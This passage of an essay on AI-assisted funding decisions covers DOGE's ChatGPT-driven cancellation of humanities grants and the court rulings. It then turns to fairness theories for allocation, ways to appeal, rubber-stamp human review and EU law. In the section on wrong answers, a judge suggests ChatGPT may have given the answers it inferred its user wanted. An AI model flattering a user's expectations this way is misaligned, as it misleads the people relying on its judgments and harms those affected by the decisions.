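McDonald noticed that some of the reasons made no sense. On 1 April, he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but he added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox then sent out cancellation notices with McDonald's name at the bottom. Only about 40 grants from the Biden administration survived.

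McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon rejected this because he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and because he had written otherwise in an email. She concluded that the DOGE employees had made the decisions.

The government also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any discrimination in the labels. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an intermediate step, but the government could not give an example of Fox disagreeing with a DEI label and keeping the grant. People formally and legally made the final decision, but for many grants nobody appears to have used the opportunity to correct ChatGPT.

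The process might not have been careful without AI either. Before using ChatGPT, Fox had searched for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

### Wrong answers and the wrong question

Classifying the whaling museum's project as DEI was a mistake on any ordinary definition of the term. A clearer definition, access to the full applications and a spot check by the agency's staff would probably have prevented it. Much of the fault lay in the wording of the question, because almost any project about people or culture relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might also have given the answers it inferred Fox wanted. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it, for example by asking the same question in neutral terms.

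The grants whose labels were accurate enough raised a more serious problem. One was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, the deadliest attack on Black people during Reconstruction, after the American Civil War. Fox testified that the film's label was right because the film focused on a single race. A better model would not have marked the grants for the whaling museum and the Roman laws for cancellation, but it would still have marked this one.

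One project planned discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT linked it to DEI. Another involved veterans in West Texas, and ChatGPT answered no. Both answers are defensible as descriptions of the projects' subjects, but McMahon found it discriminatory to cancel one grant and keep the other on that basis. She counted 1,057 grants that the government had cancelled solely because of their DEI labels, and wrote, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct."

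The question served as an eligibility rule, though it was worded as a factual one, because a project that related to DEI could not stay on the list to keep. That rule was a choice about values, and Congress had already made a different one. The law that created the agency allows it to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities and requires it to give particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions, but DOGE treated those subjects as reasons to withdraw money.

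### What the courts ruled

McMahon provisionally blocked the cancellations in July 2025. On 7 May 2026, she ruled that they had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She also found that DOGE had no legal authority to choose which grants to end. The government had argued that it need not pay for every form of expression and that a new administration could change priorities. McMahon accepted that Congress can decide what public money supports, but ruled that officials could not withdraw grants because they disliked the ideas they associated with those grants.

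She ordered the government to rescind the notices, but not to pay the grantees immediately. Some grantees had taken leave from their jobs because the grants required it. The government appealed on 6 July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In November, the Supreme Court declined to hear a separate dispute about research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, but that decision does not settle the humanities appeal.

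The ruling left the agency free to award new grants within the law. In July 2026, it announced more than $40 million in new grants, with a focus on subjects such as the founding of the United States (Veltman, 2026, *NEH announces grants supporting projects aligned with Trump's agenda*).

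## Why some allocation choices should stay open to challenge, and how

The humanities grantees could go to court because officials had broken the law, but most disputed allocations are legal. A maintainer who thinks a jury undervalued a library has no grounds to sue, and neither does a resident whose project lost by two votes. Whether they should have some other way to challenge the result depends partly on why they should accept it.

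### Why losers should accept the result

Health services face this question when they decide which treatments to pay for. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed an answer called accountability for reasonableness. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argued that a fair process is easier to establish than agreement on principles. The argument has four steps:

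1. There is too little money for everything worth funding, so some people with good claims will lose.
2. Reasonable people disagree about which claims should come first, and no shared principle settles the matter.
3. The losers therefore can't be expected to accept the result just because the winners think it is correct.
4. They can be expected to accept it if it came from a process they have reason to think fair.

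The second step matters most. *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* describes conflicts that Daniels thought theories of justice were too abstract to resolve, such as how far to favour the sickest patients when the same money could produce more health overall. The choice between a software library and a beginners' course is similar.

*What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say* lists Daniels and Sabin's four conditions for a fair process: relevance, publicity, appeals and enforcement. Funders must rely on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant, and must make those reasons public. People must be able to challenge decisions and get them revised, and somebody must make sure that all this happens. The "la Caixa" Foundation does not allow appeals against dismissal at the eligibility stage, so it would fail the appeals condition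 at that stage.

One reply is that there is no special reason to think the people who currently decide are fair. Only about 6% of Aarau's residents voted, and insiders picked many of Optimism's badgeholders. A teacher who loses money because of their votes may wonder why a model trained on a representative sample would be worse.

This is a good objection to treating any vote as fair simply because people cast it. But Daniels and Sabin require that the losers get reasons they can recognise as relevant and a real chance to change the result, not that they had their own representatives among the voters. Training a model on the right sample does not by itself provide those reasons or that chance.

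The reply does raise a problem for the relevance condition, because somebody has to decide which reasons count. *If You're a Rawlsian* objects that custom and vested interests can steer this decision if it is left to intuition. Randomly choosing who hears challenges would help, but most of those invited may decline, as they did in Optimism's round 6.

Daniels and Sabin were also making a claim about what is fair. Whether their conditions make losers more willing to accept a decision is a separate question. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* sets out a plan to study their framework in the English bodies that commissioned local health care. Some encouraging evidence comes from participatory budgeting in Aarau, where even people whose projects had lost said in a survey that Equal Shares was fairer than the usual rule.

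### Who answers for the decision

A second argument is that somebody must be able to explain a decision and answer for it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that a public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in the process and understand it. Relying more on algorithms leaves less room for both, so it threatens legitimacy even if the results improve.

Danaher gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so books may sit next to kitchenware. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks this general understanding is not enough when a government uses its power over people. Those people don't need to follow every line of code, but they must be able to examine the factors that led to a decision.

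He gives three reasons why this is difficult. Companies and governments keep some algorithms secret, machine-learning systems often can't show why they produced an answer, and new systems are built on top of old ones. Deep Funding's contest for libraries has the third problem, because some models learned from weights that another AI had proposed. A library's author would struggle to find out which AI was responsible for a low score.

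Danaher's argument concerns coercive decisions, such as those of courts and tax authorities. It applies fairly well to a city that spends residents' taxes, but less well to a sponsor giving away its own money. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. On that view, how much a funder must explain depends on what it already owes the people affected.

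Defenders of algorithms can reply that a published formula is easier to hold to account than a secret ballot. In 2025, the team behind an application on Optimism's networks could check its payment against the formula and point out an error, whereas a team that did badly in round 5 could not find out why voters had given it 1%. Danaher also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he accepts that careful design might reduce bias.

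This reply is convincing for formulas that people can read, but not for a language model that gives a score and then writes a plausible explanation, because the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the score. Even a readable formula only shows how the weights produced a payment. Somebody still has to defend the choice of weights, and after Optimism dropped its vote on algorithms, that became the job of OSO and the Optimism Foundation.

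Elections are a weak way to enforce that responsibility. In *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, Staszewski (2012) argues that voters rarely hold officials to account for specific policy choices, and that requiring officials to give reasons is a better basis for accountability. A citizen who can only approve or reject a whole funding programme is in much the same position as those voters.

### Learning to govern by governing

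A third argument, made by a citizen replying to OSO's review of retroactive funding, is that judging shared work is a skill people learn by making real decisions about things that concern them. Having power gives them a reason to ask questions and look for solutions, and without it they become apathetic. If this is right, a community that hands its judgments to AI may eventually have too few people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

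Another participant in the discussion was less hopeful about amateurs, writing that someone who has just passed high-school chemistry can't choose the winner of the Nobel Prize. There is also little evidence of learning, since Optimism's deliberation experiment found no clear effect on how well informed badgeholders felt.

The more serious objection is that governing takes time, as Optimism's badgeholders and Deep Funding's jurors found. People with long working hours or small children are less likely to have that time, so a programme meant to teach everyone to govern may mostly teach people with more free time.

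The citizen suggested letting people delegate their vote, one round at a time, to someone with relevant knowledge. They could then take part when they had time without permanently giving up their voting power. Judging fewer projects would also help, since 20 careful judgments probably provide more information than 200 hurried ones.

People could delegate to a personal AI on the same terms, but they might learn less from it. Danaher points to chess teams of a person and a computer, where top players were sometimes worse partners than weaker ones because they second-guessed the computer too often. If people get the best results by deferring to the AI, they will have little reason to practise judging for themselves.

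### Eight ways to challenge a decision

Communities and public bodies have tried many ways of challenging allocations, with mixed results.

| Method | Who can use it | What it can change | Main cost | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on budget and purpose | Eligible voters | The total and the goals | Many people's time | Optimism's citizens kept this power until the 2026 pauses |
| Veto | Whoever the rules name | Blocks or weakens a result | Little, if rarely needed | Optimism's citizens chose not to discount guests' votes |
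| Published reasons | Anyone | Nothing directly | Time to write honest ones | Helped Optimism's builders find errors in its formulas |
| Appeal | Applicants | One award or exclusion | High if many people appeal | Gitcoin restored Fileverse within 24 hours, but its team thought the timing had hurt it |
| Random audit | The funder or an outside body | The method and the cases sampled | Set by the size of the sample | Gitcoin's samples suggested that it had excluded thousands of honest donors |
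| Rival models | Anyone able to build one | The predictions the funder uses | Prizes and a jury | Deep Funding attracted many entrants, some of whom fitted the leaderboard |
| Expiry date | Whoever must approve renewal | Ends a rule or a budget | Repeated decisions and less certainty for recipients | Optimism reconsidered its budgets and methods each season |
| Courts | People with a legal claim | Cancels an unlawful decision | Lawyers' fees and long delays | Ruled for the humanities grantees after 13 months, and the government appealed |

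Only a few of these checks can correct a choice about values. Rival models can't, because they are all built to predict the same jury's answers, and a more accurate prediction doesn't help someone who thinks the jury has the wrong priorities. Courts can't overturn a choice for being unwise, only for being unlawful. Danaher adds that judges who review an algorithm would have to rely on experts to explain it.

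Votes on budget and purpose deal with values directly, but they are too blunt to change a single weight in a formula.

Vetoes take less effort because people need to act only when something has gone wrong. In round 6, for example, the Citizens' House vote on whether to discount guests' ballots took only six days, and guests' votes would have counted for less if five more of the citizens who took part had wanted a discount. The vote was therefore a real check, but citizens could also have used it to discount guests' ballots simply because guests disagreed with them.

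An expiry date forces a new decision even if nobody complains, provided renewal requires a vote in favour. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends its law on AI, contains a weaker version. It gives the European Commission certain powers for five years, then renews them automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. A funding formula on those terms could last for years because nobody had time to oppose it. But frequent expiry makes planning harder. Optimism's builders complained that they couldn't plan around a changing formula.

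### How a right of appeal can recreate the overload

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and uses AI to choose 100. Having one person read each application for 15 minutes would have taken 250 hours. If a third of the 900 rejected applicants appeal, and two people each spend half an hour on every appeal, the appeals take 300 hours, which is more than the AI saved. More than a third may appeal, because applicants can use AI to write a persuasive appeal in minutes.

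If the pool is fixed, a successful appeal takes money from other projects, whose teams may then appeal too. The funder can avoid this by holding back a small part of the pool until the appeals are over.

Separating disputes about facts from disputes about values is a better way to limit appeals than charging a fee, which would mainly discourage people with little money. A maintainer who says the funder missed half of a library's users should be able to appeal individually. A complaint that users should count for less affects every project, so it belongs in a public review of the formula before the next round. If one person won an individual appeal on that point, their project would be judged by a different standard from everyone else's.

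An appeal over a factual error can help other applicants too if the funder finds the cause and corrects the method, as OSO did after it undercounted bundled transactions.

Appeals also miss people who don't know they have a case or are too discouraged to make it. A random audit can find some of them. Checking 100 of the 900 rejections takes 100 hours if two people spend half an hour each on every case. Finding five mistakes would suggest about 45 mistaken rejections in total, though the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 100. The audit identifies only five of the people affected, but the funder can learn from it whether the method needs fixing. The number of appeals can't show this because it depends on who chooses to complain.

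### A human who approves everything

Many funders promise that a person will review the AI's recommendations, but this review is of little use if the person almost always agrees. Suppose an AI gets 50 out of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a tired reviewer overrules 2% of its decisions roughly at random. On average, the reviewer will correct one mistake and spoil 19 good decisions. Approving everything would do less damage, but it would mean the AI's decisions weren't being checked at all.

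Recent cases differ widely in how often people overruled AI. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, reviewers reinstated more than a third of the applications the AI had flagged. Deep Funding's maintainers changed only a few of the prefilled weights in 2026. The government could not show that Justin Fox had ever overruled ChatGPT to spare a humanities grant in 2025.

These differences alone don't measure deference. The maintainers may have changed few weights because the rest were about right, and the foundation's AI may have made more mistakes. None of the three cases included a comparison group that judged the same items without seeing the AI's answers. The cases do show that having a person in the process can provide anything from a serious check to almost none.

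The reviewers' task probably explains part of the difference. At "la Caixa", they had to decide whether a flagged application deserved another chance, so their whole job was to look for the AI's mistakes. Fox, by contrast, was looking for grants to cancel. Danaher warns that even willing reviewers may be unable to question a system too complex to understand. If only specialists can understand it, everyone else has to trust them.

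A funder can test its reviewers by planting some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch. It can also ask them to record their own judgment before they see the AI's, which shows how often they change their minds to match it. This takes longer, so it may be practical only for a random sample. If the reviewers catch almost none of the planted errors, the funder should stop describing their approval as a safeguard. Calling it one would suggest that somebody had considered the decision, although the applicant would have nobody who could explain it.

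### What European law requires

Two EU laws cover some automated funding decisions, but they leave out most of the schemes that pay for public goods.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It has exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises with safeguards. A company or city department that loses a grant can't rely on the GDPR because it protects only individuals.

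A funder might try to avoid this rule by having a person approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether individuals qualify for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce or withdraw it. *Recital 58* explains that people who apply for such help usually depend on it and are in a vulnerable position. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024) collects examples of harm already caused by the kinds of systems the Act lists as high-risk.

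An AI that decides which families receive housing support would therefore be high-risk. One that ranks playgrounds for a city ballot or divides money among software libraries normally wouldn't be, because it doesn't judge anyone's right to essential help. The European Commission also excludes systems that only recommend which official should assess an application.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category, according to Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). This makes the AI Act broader than the GDPR in one respect, although the guidelines published in May 2026 were a draft.

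Most of the duties have not started. The 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers keep up to date.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act's general rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems that decide on public assistance |
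| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems |

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, though not to a new decision, when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even if a person made the final decision. The amendment left the right's starting date at 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

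The legal limits on the humanities cancellations came from older American law, which applies whether or not the government uses AI. All these rules are less likely to apply to private schemes such as Deep Funding, so an unhappy recipient will usually depend on whatever right of appeal the organisers choose to offer.
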